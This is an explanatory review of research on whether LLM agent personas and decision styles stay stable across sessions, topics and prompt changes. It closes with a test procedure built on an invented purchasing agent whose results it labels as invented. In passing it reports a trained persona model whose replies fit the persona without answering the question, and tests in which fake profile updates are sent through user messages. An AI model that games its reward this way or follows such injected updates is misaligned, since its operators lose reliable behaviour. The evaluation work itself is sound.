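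Consistency, the share of replies the judge accepted, rose by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. Reinforcement learning beat ordinary training on example conversations in all three roles, and consistency stayed high as conversations grew longer. Abdulhai and colleagues say the method reduced inconsistency by over 55%, which is a different quantity from the increase in consistency. For example, a rise in consistency from 0.60 to 0.95 is a 58% increase, but it reduces inconsistency by 88%, from 0.40 to 0.05.

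These percentages can't be compared directly with the 87% for behaviour-specific reminders, which is how much more slowly a symptom score declined. Both results also share a weakness, because each correction was evaluated with the same measure that guided it. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked people to assess conversations from the trained model, and they confirmed the improvement, but they assessed only ten conversations. In a larger exercise, human raters agreed only weakly about what counted as consistent, with an average κ of 0.30.

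Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also penalise justified shifts, such as a patient feeling better after good advice. A judge that checked Marlow's replies against the word "sceptical" might mark it down for recommending a pump that three independent hospitals had found reliable. To avoid this, the developer would have to reward Marlow for checking where the evidence came from, whatever it then recommended.

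## What tests across separate sessions have found

A persona that fades during one session may return at full strength in the next, because the new session starts without the earlier conversation. It may also return slightly changed. Researchers have to question the same agent in separate sessions to find out. Most tests that do this measure how well the agent remembers facts or describes itself, and only a few measure how it makes decisions.

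### What Hindsight's scores cover

Latimer and colleagues say that other memory systems fail to provide a stable reasoning style, among other things, but their own tests did not measure this. Their main test, LongMemEval, has 500 questions about conversations spread over roughly 50 sessions. Their system, Hindsight, answered 83.6% of them correctly with a small open model, 89.0% with a larger one, and 91.4% when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the answers. The small model scored 39.0% when it was given the raw history instead. On questions that combined information from several sessions, Hindsight raised the small model's score from 21.1% to 79.7%.

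Gains of that size are good evidence that the memory works. Hindsight's lead over rival products is less certain, because GPT-OSS-120B judged its answers, while the rivals' scores come from another company's report that used GPT-4o as the judge. When Hindsight ran on the small model, it led one rival, Supermemory running on GPT-4o, by only 2 points.

The scores provide almost no evidence about personas, since Hindsight ran with a neutral profile and a β of 0.2. Even the "preference" questions concern only the user, and the judge is instructed to accept an answer if it "recalls and utilizes the user's personal information correctly". The preference category also seems small. All its published percentages fit a set of 30 questions, and in a set that size, Hindsight's 80.0% with Gemini and 86.7% with the larger open model would differ by two answers.

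In their July 2026 paper, Latimer and colleagues acknowledge that no formal user study has validated the way opinions change. They describe a live demonstration in which two agents with different profiles form different opinions from the same facts, but like the remote-work example, this is an illustration rather than a measurement.

It is therefore unknown whether a sceptical and a trusting agent with the same Hindsight memories would decide differently, or whether any difference would last into the next session. It is also unknown how a strong profile affects recall. An agent with scepticism set to 5 might decline to answer whenever a memory looked doubtful, which would raise its score on LongMemEval's unanswerable questions and lower it on the rest.

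### The same questions in a new session

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) based the method in *PICON* on a declassified CIA report about how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. An interrogator model first asks an agent ten background questions, such as its year of birth and whether it has children. It then asks 40 more, many of which build on earlier answers. An agent that says it is a professor may have to give the code of a course it taught, which the software looks up on the web. Finally, the interrogator repeats the ten background questions.

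Some agents changed their answers even though the earlier ones were still in the conversation. One agent changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944. To test whether the long interrogation caused these changes, Kim and colleagues cleared the conversation and asked the ten background questions again in a new session, using eight systems with ten personas each.

| System | Type | New session, same order | New session, shuffled order, greedy decoding |
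|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPersona | Prompted | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Human Simulacra | Prompted | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Nemotron | Prompted | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | Prompted | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Twin 2K 500 | Prompted | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| OpenCharacter | Trained | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Character.ai | Commercial service | 0.55 | Not tested |
| Consistent LLM | Trained | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The score is the share of questions on which the two answers matched, so Consistent LLM's answers matched on only about three questions in ten.

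The prompted systems did much better than the trained ones, but this isn't a fair comparison of prompting with training. All five prompted systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while Abdulhai and colleagues trained Consistent LLM, a persona model, from the small Llama 3.1 8B. Consistent LLM also often failed to answer the question. In the main interrogation it rarely contradicted itself, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but only 20% of its replies were substantive. Its training rewarded replies that fitted the persona, which a reply can do without answering the question. Two replies to the same question are unlikely to match if neither answers it.

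Gaps in a profile may also make answers inconsistent across sessions. If Marlow's profile leaves out how long it has worked for the clinic, the model has to invent an answer, and Marlow may say three years in March and eight in September. The clinic could prevent this by adding the missing fact to the profile or storing Marlow's first answer in the memory bank.

Greedy decoding doesn't remove variation caused by changes in the prompt. It makes a model choose the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. But Kim and colleagues also shuffled the questions in their greedy runs, so each question followed different earlier answers, and the prompt was no longer the same. Since the decoding method and the question order changed together, the fall from 0.31 to 0.15 doesn't mean that greedy decoding itself caused it.

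*PICON* tests only facts about the persona. Kim and colleagues left out speaking style, values and personality, partly because real people vary in these without contradicting themselves. Marlow could stop questioning suppliers and still score a perfect 1.00 by giving the same job, employer and start date in every session.

### Knowing a profile and deciding by it

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) introduced PAI-Bench, which comes closer to testing reasoning. The benchmark has 16 invented profiles, each with a name, a mission, a ranking of values, a way of addressing a human collaborator, and a lineage of earlier agents. Zhao and Zhao gave the profiles to three versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol. They tested each of the 48 combinations of profile and model in 32 separate conversations, which produced 1,536 answers.

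The software saved each profile once, in a private file, and loaded it at the start of every conversation. The model therefore received the profile 32 times, and unlike Paul, the agents never lost it. The test shows how a model uses a profile it reliably receives.

All 48 agents answered correctly when asked to name their immediate predecessor in their lineage. In a separate prompt, they were asked to introduce themselves in four sentences, covering who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator. Only 1 of the 48 introductions named the predecessor, while 14 included the agent's own name and 42 included the collaborator's.

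The agents still had access to their lineage but didn't mention it until asked directly. In a follow-up with Luna and eight profiles, Zhao and Zhao replaced the vague wording with a direct request for each item, including the agent's "direct identity parent". The number of introductions that named the earlier agent rose from 0 to 7.

Other names in the prompt also affected how the agent introduced itself. The startup text described the software that ran the agent, and 39 of the 48 introductions used that software's name. When Zhao and Zhao replaced it with a neutral label in another follow-up, introductions with the agent's own full name rose from 1 of 8 to 7 of 8. A clinic whose prompt names the harness "PurchaseBot" might find Marlow using that name too, and could mistake this for a lost persona when the cause is the second name in the prompt.

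The decision questions matter more for reasoning style. Zhao and Zhao paired profiles whose values made the right plan for one agent wrong for the other. Both agents in a pair received the same descriptions of lawful, equally feasible plans. A pair counted as a success only if both agents chose correctly, so a model couldn't do well by always picking the plan it would choose without a profile. Most questions offered four plans, and guessing on those would get both answers right about 6% of the time (¼ × ¼).

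| Model | Pairs right, fully invented profiles | Pairs right, profiles drawing on historical figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 of 28 | 22 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 of 28 | 27 of 28 |

Sol nearly always decided as its profile required, while Terra usually failed on at least one of the two profiles, even though it named its predecessor correctly every time. This is some of the clearest evidence that recalling a profile and acting on it are separate abilities, but it isn't conclusive. No question asked the agents to state their ranking of values, so Terra may have misread the ranking rather than failed to apply it. Some failures may also have come from leaving out the required decision label.

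An LLM judge also rated the agents' behaviour on a wider set of tasks and gave partial credit. On the fully invented profiles, Luna and Terra scored almost the same, 56.2% and 56.8%, although Luna got more than twice as many pairs right. The average score alone could therefore have hidden Terra's weakness on the pairs.

Most of the decision questions also told the agents to "Choose by the highest differentiating stable priority", meaning the highest-ranked value on which the plans differ. Marlow's manager won't include a reminder to be sceptical in every request, and an agent that applies its values when told to might ignore them in ordinary work.

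Reasoning style includes how an agent handles evidence as well as how it uses a ranking of values to choose between plans. Zhao and Zhao include rules for handling evidence in their definition of consistent behaviour, but none of their 32 questions tests these rules separately, for example by having an agent decide whether a six-week trial conducted by the seller is good evidence. The closest questions test whether an agent rejects false claims about its own identity.

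To test deliberate changes to the profile, a system message in some conversations changed the ranking of values, and later conversations tested whether the agent followed the new ranking. The agent was supposed to ignore user messages that imitated such an update. The judge's average scores for these tests ranged from 51.6% to 89.1%, depending on the model and the set of profiles. Real updates always came in system messages and false ones in user messages, so an agent could pass just by noticing the type of message. That would protect Marlow from a false update sent by a salesperson, but not from one made by somebody who could edit the system prompt.

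Zhao and Zhao collected one answer to each question from each combination of model and profile, all on the same day. They found that a profile can shape decisions in fresh conversations, but they didn't test how much those decisions would vary if the agents answered again, or whether the decisions would stay the same after months of stored memories or a change of model.

### A 12.5-point gap between judges

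Zhao and Zhao also had several models grade the same answers. On the fully invented profiles, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average of 81.3%, GPT-6 Astra gave 75.4%, and Claude Opus 5 gave 62.9%, which is 12.5 points below Astra. When Astra graded, the tested models Sol and Luna were 10 points apart, and Sol and Terra were 19 points apart. Changing the judge can therefore affect the average about as much as changing the agent's model.

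The three judges agreed that Sol was best and Terra worst, but Astra and Claude gave identical grades to fewer than half of the answers. This suggests that rankings are safer to rely on than exact scores. The instructions called for a grade of zero when the correct decision was missing or didn't have the required label. Of the 42 such answers, Astra gave some credit to 28 and Claude to none. But Claude also gave zero to a faithful paraphrase of an agent's mission, so following this rule doesn't make it the better judge overall.

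If the clinic used Astra to grade Marlow in March and Claude in September, Marlow's score could fall by 12 points even if its answers stayed the same. The clinic should keep all the old answers and have one judge grade both sets. For purchases, it could have Marlow write "buy", "wait" or "reject" on a separate line and count the results without a judge.

### Fifty sessions at each strength

Measuring how much a persona varies from one session to the next takes more than one answer per question. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 separate sessions for almost every combination of seven models, three prompt formats and personas with low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms. A further group of sessions used no persona. In each session, the model wrote a story about a working day and filled in a questionnaire about itself. Three LLM judges then rated the story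 without seeing the persona. The questionnaire and the judges' ratings are both scored from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Average self-rating | Spread (standard deviation) | Average judges' rating | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Low | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| High | 29.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 2.7 |

The three strengths stayed well apart on average. The choice of persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in self-ratings and 89.5% in the judges' ratings. These percentages are less impressive than they look because they depend on how different the personas were from one another. A test with two similar personas would give a much lower figure even if each were just as steady.

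The moderate persona varied most, partly because its strength depended on the prompt format. Its average self-rating was 21.1 when the prompt used words such as "often" and 15.1 when it used numbers. For the high persona, self-ratings differed by only about 2 points between the two formats. The moderate persona's strength also varied by model, with judges giving Claude's moderate stories an average of 10.0 and GPT-5.1's 18.6. A middle setting such as a scepticism of 3, or a β of 0.5, may be just as open to interpretation.

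When the models had no persona, their self-descriptions included a fair number of symptoms but their stories showed few, so here too self-descriptions were a poor guide to behaviour. The judges' ratings of the stories are more trustworthy. Five psychologists rated 20 of the stories, and their average ratings agreed closely with the judges'.

In longer conversations, however, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that the judges' ratings of the high persona fell by 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18, while its self-rating hardly changed. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast between separate runs and continued conversation. Across 50 separate runs, the simulated patients' questionnaire scores typically varied by only 2% to 4% of their average in five of six models. But over nine exchanges of neutral conversation, their scores rose gradually in four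 of five models. Consistency across runs also did not ensure accuracy, since the simulated patients tended to report more severe symptoms than the published cases they were based on.

Both studies suggest that a persona starts each new session in much the same state and drifts from it as the conversation grows. Starting a new session may therefore be a simple way to restore the persona. This would probably help Marlow less, because its memory bank carries earlier verdicts into the next session, whereas the simulated patients and workers began each run with no history.

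### Reordered and reworded questions

Personas look less steady when the order or wording of the questions changes. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. They put the questions in 250 random orders and tried 100 rewordings of each question. The models answered one question at a time, with their previous answers still in the conversation.

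Reordering alone could shift the scores considerably, even with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token. Greedy decoding didn't fix this weakness in *PICON* either. Larger models were more consistent, but those above 400 billion parameters still had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 4 in nine out of ten runs and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. That much variation does little harm to a personality profile, but it could matter if a harness approved purchases above a fixed score.

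Reasoning before answering usually increased the variation. Tosato and colleagues found that models wrote different justifications in different runs, which led to different answers. Reasoning also tended to raise the models' confidence in each token, so a confident answer wasn't necessarily repeatable. Adding a persona had mixed effects. Models playing a Buddhist monk gave steadier answers than the default assistant, while models playing a person with schizophrenia gave more variable ones.

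*CAPE* (2025) found that conversation history made answers more consistent in seven older models, whereas Tosato and colleagues found that it could make small models much more variable. *CAPE* also found that history shifted the models' apparent personality. These results needn't conflict, because a model that has just described itself as cautious will probably keep doing so, but a different first question could have led it to describe itself as bold. The GPT models in *CAPE* handled reordered questions well, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 8B did not.

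In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) had models with personas answer multiple-choice questions. Changing the format of the task prompt destabilized the answers more than changing the temperature did, which is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A clinic that rewrites its purchase form between March and September could therefore change Marlow's decisions without changing the profile.

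### From one topic to another

Marlow should be sceptical about scheduling software and cleaning contracts as well as pumps. Few published studies test whether a persona's reasoning carries over to an unrelated topic. In the simulated surgery department, personas changed decisions across 20 cases, but every case involved the same condition. ContextEcho moved from coding to unrelated questions, but it did not assign a persona.

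The most relevant evidence comes from *The Story Shapes the Agent*, which placed the same ten personas in three games with different stories. For each game, it recorded how each persona's behaviour differed from the average of all ten, then correlated those differences between games. A correlation of 1 would mean that a persona differed from the average in the same way in every story, and 0 would mean that its differences in one story had no relationship to those in another.

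Five of the ten personas had positive correlations in all three models. The sociable, collaborative persona was the most consistent, with an average of 0.44. A persona that thought in broad concepts had negative correlations in all three, averaging −0.13, so the ways it stood out in one story tended to reverse in another. Results also varied by model, and the confident, decisive persona had a correlation of 0.73 in Llama but −0.15 in GPT-OSS.

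Software trained to recognise ten personas in one game identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing. A new story may change how every persona behaves, which would cause errors even if the differences between personas remained. The correlations are therefore more informative. They suggest that only some styles carry over to a new setting, and that a developer can't assume the same result after changing the model.

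Personas are much easier to recognise by what they write about. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), software that used words and short strings of letters matched social media posts to the correct one of 43 personas 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. A nurse who often mentions the ward would be easy to identify this way, whether or not the nurse reasoned distinctively.

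A viewpoint can also show in what a writer includes. *LLMpedia* (2026) compared encyclopedia articles that models wrote on the same subjects with different political personas. Articles written with the left-leaning persona gave more space to progressive figures, while those written with the conservative persona gave more to established institutional figures. The effect on an article's structure depended heavily on the model. On a scale from 0 for no shared section headings to 1 for identical ones, Llama 3.3 70B's articles scored 0.77 to 0.98 across personas, while GPT-5-mini's scored 0.02 to 0.06 on the main topics. GPT-5-mini might choose new headings every time, so the low scores alone don't prove the persona caused the difference.

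Two other findings are reasons not to generalise from tests on a single topic. Guerra-Solano and Li found that answers given in a persona were less stable in mathematics and common-sense questions than in other areas. An earlier study, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), had models play characters in conversations on different topics and then answer a questionnaire about the characters' values. It measured whether the characters kept the same ranking relative to each other, for example whether the one who cared most about tradition after one conversation still did after another. Every model was less stable than people are, even though the comparison favoured the models. This shows that the topic of a conversation can affect how a character describes its values, but it does not show whether the topic would change the character's decisions.

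### What each study tested

The table uses "identity" for how an agent names or describes itself, including its answers to personality questionnaires.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Facts, identity, tone or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latimer and colleagues | Neutral profile, β of 0.2 | Memory system, model | Facts, mostly about users |
| Kim and colleagues | Persona, ten background questions | Session, and in some runs question order and decoding | Facts about the persona |
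| Zhao and Zhao | Stored profile, apart from planned updates, and harness | Conversation, question, model | Identity, and reasoning from ranked values |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Writing task and questionnaire | Session, persona strength, prompt format, model | Identity and tone |
| *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* | Patient's case, questionnaire | Session, length of conversation, model | Identity |
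| Tosato and colleagues | Meaning of the questions | Order, wording, persona, reasoning mode, model | Identity |
| *CAPE* | Personality questions | Conversation history, question order, model | Identity |
| Guerra-Solano and Li | Multiple-choice task | Prompt format, temperature, subject, model | Reasoning, judged only by the chosen answer |
| *The Story Shapes the Agent* | Ten personas | Game story, model | Behaviour that partly reflects reasoning |
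| *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* | Set of 43 personas | Post, model | Tone and subject matter |
| *LLMpedia* | Subject of the article | Political persona, model | Tone and choice of content |
| *Stick to your Role!* | Characters, values questionnaire | Topic of the earlier conversation, model | Identity |

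## How to test an agent for a stable reasoning style

None of those studies varied a persona's strength, the session and the topic together while measuring decisions. An operator can run such a test with one agent, a set of old cases and several thousand short runs. The procedure below uses Marlow as an example, and all of Marlow's results are invented.

### Setting up the comparison

The test compares two opposite profiles and a neutral one. Marlow's sceptical profile is (5, 5, 1), so its opposite should be (1, 5, 1) and the neutral version (3, 5, 1). Only scepticism changes, so any difference in the results must come from that trait.

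| Factor | Versions for Marlow |
|---|---|
| Profile | Sceptical, neutral, trusting |
| Strength | Mild, medium and strong wording |
| Topic | Pumps, scheduling software, cleaning contracts |
| Session | New session, another new session a week later, session resumed after long use |

These factors give 81 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If each topic has 20 flimsy claims and 20 sound ones, and Marlow judges each claim five times, the full test needs 16,200 answers. An operator with less money could test all three strengths in a new session and only the chosen one in the other sessions. This smaller test wouldn't show whether a strong persona fades sooner than a mild one.

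The neutral profile should also be tested at all three strengths. It has little scepticism or trust to strengthen, so if its answers change with the setting, the wording used to set the strength is probably affecting them directly. A few runs with no profile show how the model decides by default.

The clinic should use old claims that are now known to be sound or unsound. For each claim, it prepares a file with the supplier's statement, the details of the trial and any relevant records. The harness turns off memory retrieval and gives every profile the same file. Bai and colleagues confirmed that their replayed case reports were the same in all 360 runs.

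For the long-use session, the tester first gives each version of Marlow the same few hundred ordinary requests, then presents each claim in a separate copy of that session. Each copy keeps Marlow's earlier replies, because they are part of how long use affects a persona. The tester adds Marlow's stored opinions only in a later run.

Claims that are too easy make the test useless. When Ding and colleagues first tested whether a reminder improved formatting in long coding sessions, the model passed all 900 trials, with or without the reminder. They then wrote harder tasks and kept those that the model passed between 30% and 90% of the time without help. The clinic could run a similar pilot with the neutral profile and drop claims that Marlow always accepts or always declines.

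### Measuring reasoning as well as tone

Marlow should follow its "buy", "wait" or "reject" line with a list of any further evidence it wants, so that software can count both.

The options an agent can choose from affect how much of a persona's effect the test detects. In the simulated surgery department, every type of chair planned surgery in at least 88% of rulings. The personas mainly changed whether the chair operated at once or ordered more tests, so a yes-or-no question about surgery would have missed most of the effect.

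To see what Marlow checks, the tester can run the claims again with only a summary in the prompt and a fixed set of documents that Marlow may open. The software records which ones Marlow opens before deciding. According to *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, looking up one charge doesn't justify refunding another, even if the amounts match. The tester can score these checks by the same rule, giving Marlow no credit for reading another pump's repair log.

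An LLM judge can also assess the written reasoning. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) uses a judge to label each step an agent takes and decide whether the evidence available at that point supports it. But neither a log nor a written explanation proves what the model relied on. A better test is to change one fact in the file. If the file attributes the trial to three independent hospitals instead of the supplier, a sceptical Marlow should become more willing to buy. If Marlow complains about weak evidence in both versions and always makes the same decision, its scepticism may affect only its wording.

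Tone needs a separate score from reasoning, and it may reasonably vary with context. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) gives the example of an extroverted agent that jokes in small talk but becomes neutral and businesslike in a negotiation. Marlow could likewise be gentler with a nurse than with a salesperson and still examine both people's evidence equally closely.

### Calculating the slant

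For this test, Marlow declines a claim if it answers "wait" or "reject". The slant is the gap between the opposite profiles on the same files:

slant = % of claims declined by the sceptical profile − % declined by the trusting profile

Suppose an agent declines 58% of flimsy pump claims with the sceptical profile at medium strength and 27% with the trusting profile, a slant of 31 percentage points. If it declines 30% with the neutral profile, most of the slant comes from the sceptical profile, and the trusting wording has very little effect.

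The strength setting works if the slant grows with it, for example from 12 points at mild to 31 at medium and 44 at strong. The steps needn't be equal, and a calibration curve can show how much slant each setting produces. The style persists if the slant at a given setting stays stable across sessions and topics.

The tester should calculate the slant on sound claims separately. If it is also 31 points, the sceptical profile is making Marlow decline more claims regardless of the evidence. A useful sceptic declines many more flimsy claims than a trusting agent does, but only a few more sound ones. The tester should also measure accuracy separately for sound and flimsy claims, to see how much any excess scepticism reduces it.

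Each topic needs its own calculation because the topic can affect behaviour more than the persona does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, three games offered the same kinds of action in the same sequence of stages, but the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in information-gathering as the persona did. Marlow might decline more cleaning contracts than pumps under every profile, so the test is whether the sceptical and trusting profiles still differ within each topic.

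### Two agents with the same start

The following invented results are for flimsy claims about pumps, with the persona set to medium strength. Each percentage comes from 100 answers, because each of the 20 claims was run five times. Sessions 1 and 2 are new, and session 3 resumes after long use.

| Session | Agent A: sceptical | Agent A: trusting | Agent A: slant | Agent B: sceptical | Agent B: trusting | Agent B: slant |
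|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 27% | 31 | 58% | 27% | 31 |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 23 | 52% | 29% | 23 |
| 3 | 57% | 27% | 30 | 31% | 29% | 2 |
| Average | 55.7% | 27.7% | 28.0 | 47.0% | 28.3% | 18.7 |

Agent B's persona worked in two sessions and almost vanished in the third. Its average slant of 18.7 points makes the persona look only somewhat weaker, and the median, 23, would hide the failure even more. The operator should therefore check every session and set a minimum slant that each one has to reach.

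Within a session, taking the median of repeated runs limits the influence of one odd run. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), each persona answered a questionnaire five times with the questions in different orders, and the median became its score. But if the test is meant to show whether a persona disappears after a restart, the odd session may be the most important result.

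### Deciding what counts as a change

Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. With 100 answers per profile, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of a change in slant between two sessions is about 9 points. The drop from 31 to 23 could easily be chance, but Agent B's drop from 31 to 2 probably isn't, because it is about three times the standard error.

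This calculation treats all 100 answers as independent, but five answers to the same claim tend to be alike. The tester therefore learns less about future purchases from 20 claims judged five times each than from 100 claims judged once, so on a fixed budget, adding claims is usually better than adding repeats. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can repeatedly draw random sets of claims from the results, keeping all the answers to each claim together, and recalculate the slant each time.

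A small test can miss a large change, so finding no change doesn't prove that nothing changed. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any change is small. The tester sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the change has to fit entirely inside that margin.

The margin should depend on the consequences. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the differences that mattered for choosing a model were 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The clinic might choose 10 points for Marlow if it could tolerate at most one extra purchase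 for every ten flimsy claims. It has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or it could pick one that Marlow passes.

Agent A's slant fell by only 1 point between sessions 1 and 3, but it fails this test because a loss of more than 10 points is still possible. The 90% interval for the change runs from about −16 to +14. Pooling all three topics would give 300 answers per profile in each session. If the percentages stayed the same, the interval would narrow to about −9.9 to +7.9, and the agent would barely pass. The clinic would need more claims than that for the agent to pass by a clear margin.

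When a tester runs many sessions, one may show a low slant by chance, so the tester should repeat a suspicious session with new runs before concluding that the persona has gone. If the slant returns only after a restart, the restart partly explains its return.

### Retest scores and their limits

Psychologists often measure stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). The absolute-agreement version measures whether scores stay the same, not only whether they keep the same order. Suppose Marlow declines three claims 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in March, and 10%, 40% and 70% of the time in September. The ordinary correlation between the two months is 1, although Marlow has become less cautious about all three claims. The absolute-agreement ICC is below 1 because of that shift.

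*Elder-Sim* (2026), which tested simulated elderly people, used the conventional labels for ICC: at least 0.90 is excellent, 0.75 to 0.89 good, 0.50 to 0.74 moderate, and anything lower poor. An agent can have a good ICC even if it has lost its persona. If the test includes both absurd claims and excellent ones, almost any competent agent will decline the absurd ones every time. Marlow could therefore score well after losing most of its scepticism, so testers should report the slant as well as the ICC.

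Simple agreement between runs can also mislead, because an agent that always answers "wait" gets a perfect score. In the surgery experiment, agreement corrected for chance was 0.20 for the autocratic chair and 0.31 for the avoidant one, no higher than the 0.31 without a persona.

### Checking the judges

Tone and the quality of an explanation still need an LLM judge, and the judge's reliability needs testing too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts disagreed with its majority verdict for that pair. It took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 runs 95% of the time. The study deliberately paired answers of similar quality, so judges should be more consistent when the difference is obvious.

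Repeats reduce random variation, but they don't correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that taking five votes instead of one from a small Qwen judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The judge made almost the same errors each time. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

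A judge can be very consistent and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Qwen 3 8B had a retest reliability of 0.992 but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though they showed every pair in both orders. Anyone asking a judge which of two Marlow answers is more sceptical should therefore ask again with the order swapped. Norman and colleagues also recommend correcting a judge's agreement with humans for chance. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85% of the time, but its corrected score was only 0.51.

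The clinic should use at least two judges from different companies, hide the profile and session from every judge, and report each judge's scores separately. If the judges disagree about whether the slant exists, averaging their scores won't resolve the disagreement.

The clinic should also record each judge's exact version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. After a minor update, one Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. If its scores have bunched together, the clinic shouldn't use it for that task. If the ranking has changed, the clinic needs to score the old answers again. If every score has shifted by a similar amount, a simple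 adjustment may be enough.

People should also check a sample of responses. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), two authors independently labelled 150 responses, spread evenly over three tasks and balanced across models. They compared their labels with each other's and with the judge's. A second run of the judge on 200 responses gave the same classification for 96.5% of them. Rerunning the judge measures only its repeatability, so it can't replace human labelling.

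Marlow's sample should include answers from every profile and many from late in long sessions. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that agreement among their three LLM judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 of a conversation to 0.69 at turn 18. Their human experts checked only the short stories, not these conversations. Judges may be least reliable late in long sessions, when a persona is most likely to have faded.

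### Finding the cause of a failure

The easiest check is to read the prompt that the model received, as Fraile Navarro did with Paul. If Agent B's slant returns as soon as the harness resends the profile, the profile's absence probably caused the problem. If the profile was in the prompt throughout, the long history may have weakened its effect, which a new session with the same facts can test.

If stored opinions seem to widen the slant, the tester can run the claims after long use, both with and without those opinions. If the slant is 30 points without them and 44 with them, the opinions account for 14 points. The tester can then give the sceptical agent's opinions to the trusting agent. If the trusting agent begins to decline more claims, those opinions can make an agent more sceptical even without the sceptical profile.

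When the slant appears in only one topic, the profile may be too abstract. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, personas carried over better from one story to another when their descriptions named something the agent could do, such as talking to people. Removing those words from one persona cut its consistency between stories by 95%. An instruction like "ask who ran the trial" is therefore more likely than "be sceptical" to work for both pumps and cleaning contracts.

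| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No gap at any setting | The profile isn't reaching the model, its wording is too vague, or the claims are too easy | Read the full prompt, then try a concrete instruction on harder claims |
| The same gap at every setting | The settings produce the same text, or the model treats the wordings alike | Compare the prompts, then test wordings that differ more |
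| A gap in tone only | The model has adopted the persona's manner but doesn't decide by it | Change who ran the trial and see whether the decision changes |
| A gap in one topic only | The profile doesn't name actions that apply elsewhere | Add such an action and test a new topic |
| A gap lost after resumption | The harness left out the profile, or the long history weakened it | Compare the prompts before and after, then resend the profile |
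| A gap that widens with stored opinions | The agent is treating its old verdicts as evidence | Repeat the test with only the raw facts |
| A large gap on sound claims too | The wording encourages refusal rather than scrutiny | Lower the strength and compare accuracy on sound and flimsy claims |
| A gap that only one judge finds | The judge is biased, or its version has changed | Count the decisions and have people score a sample |
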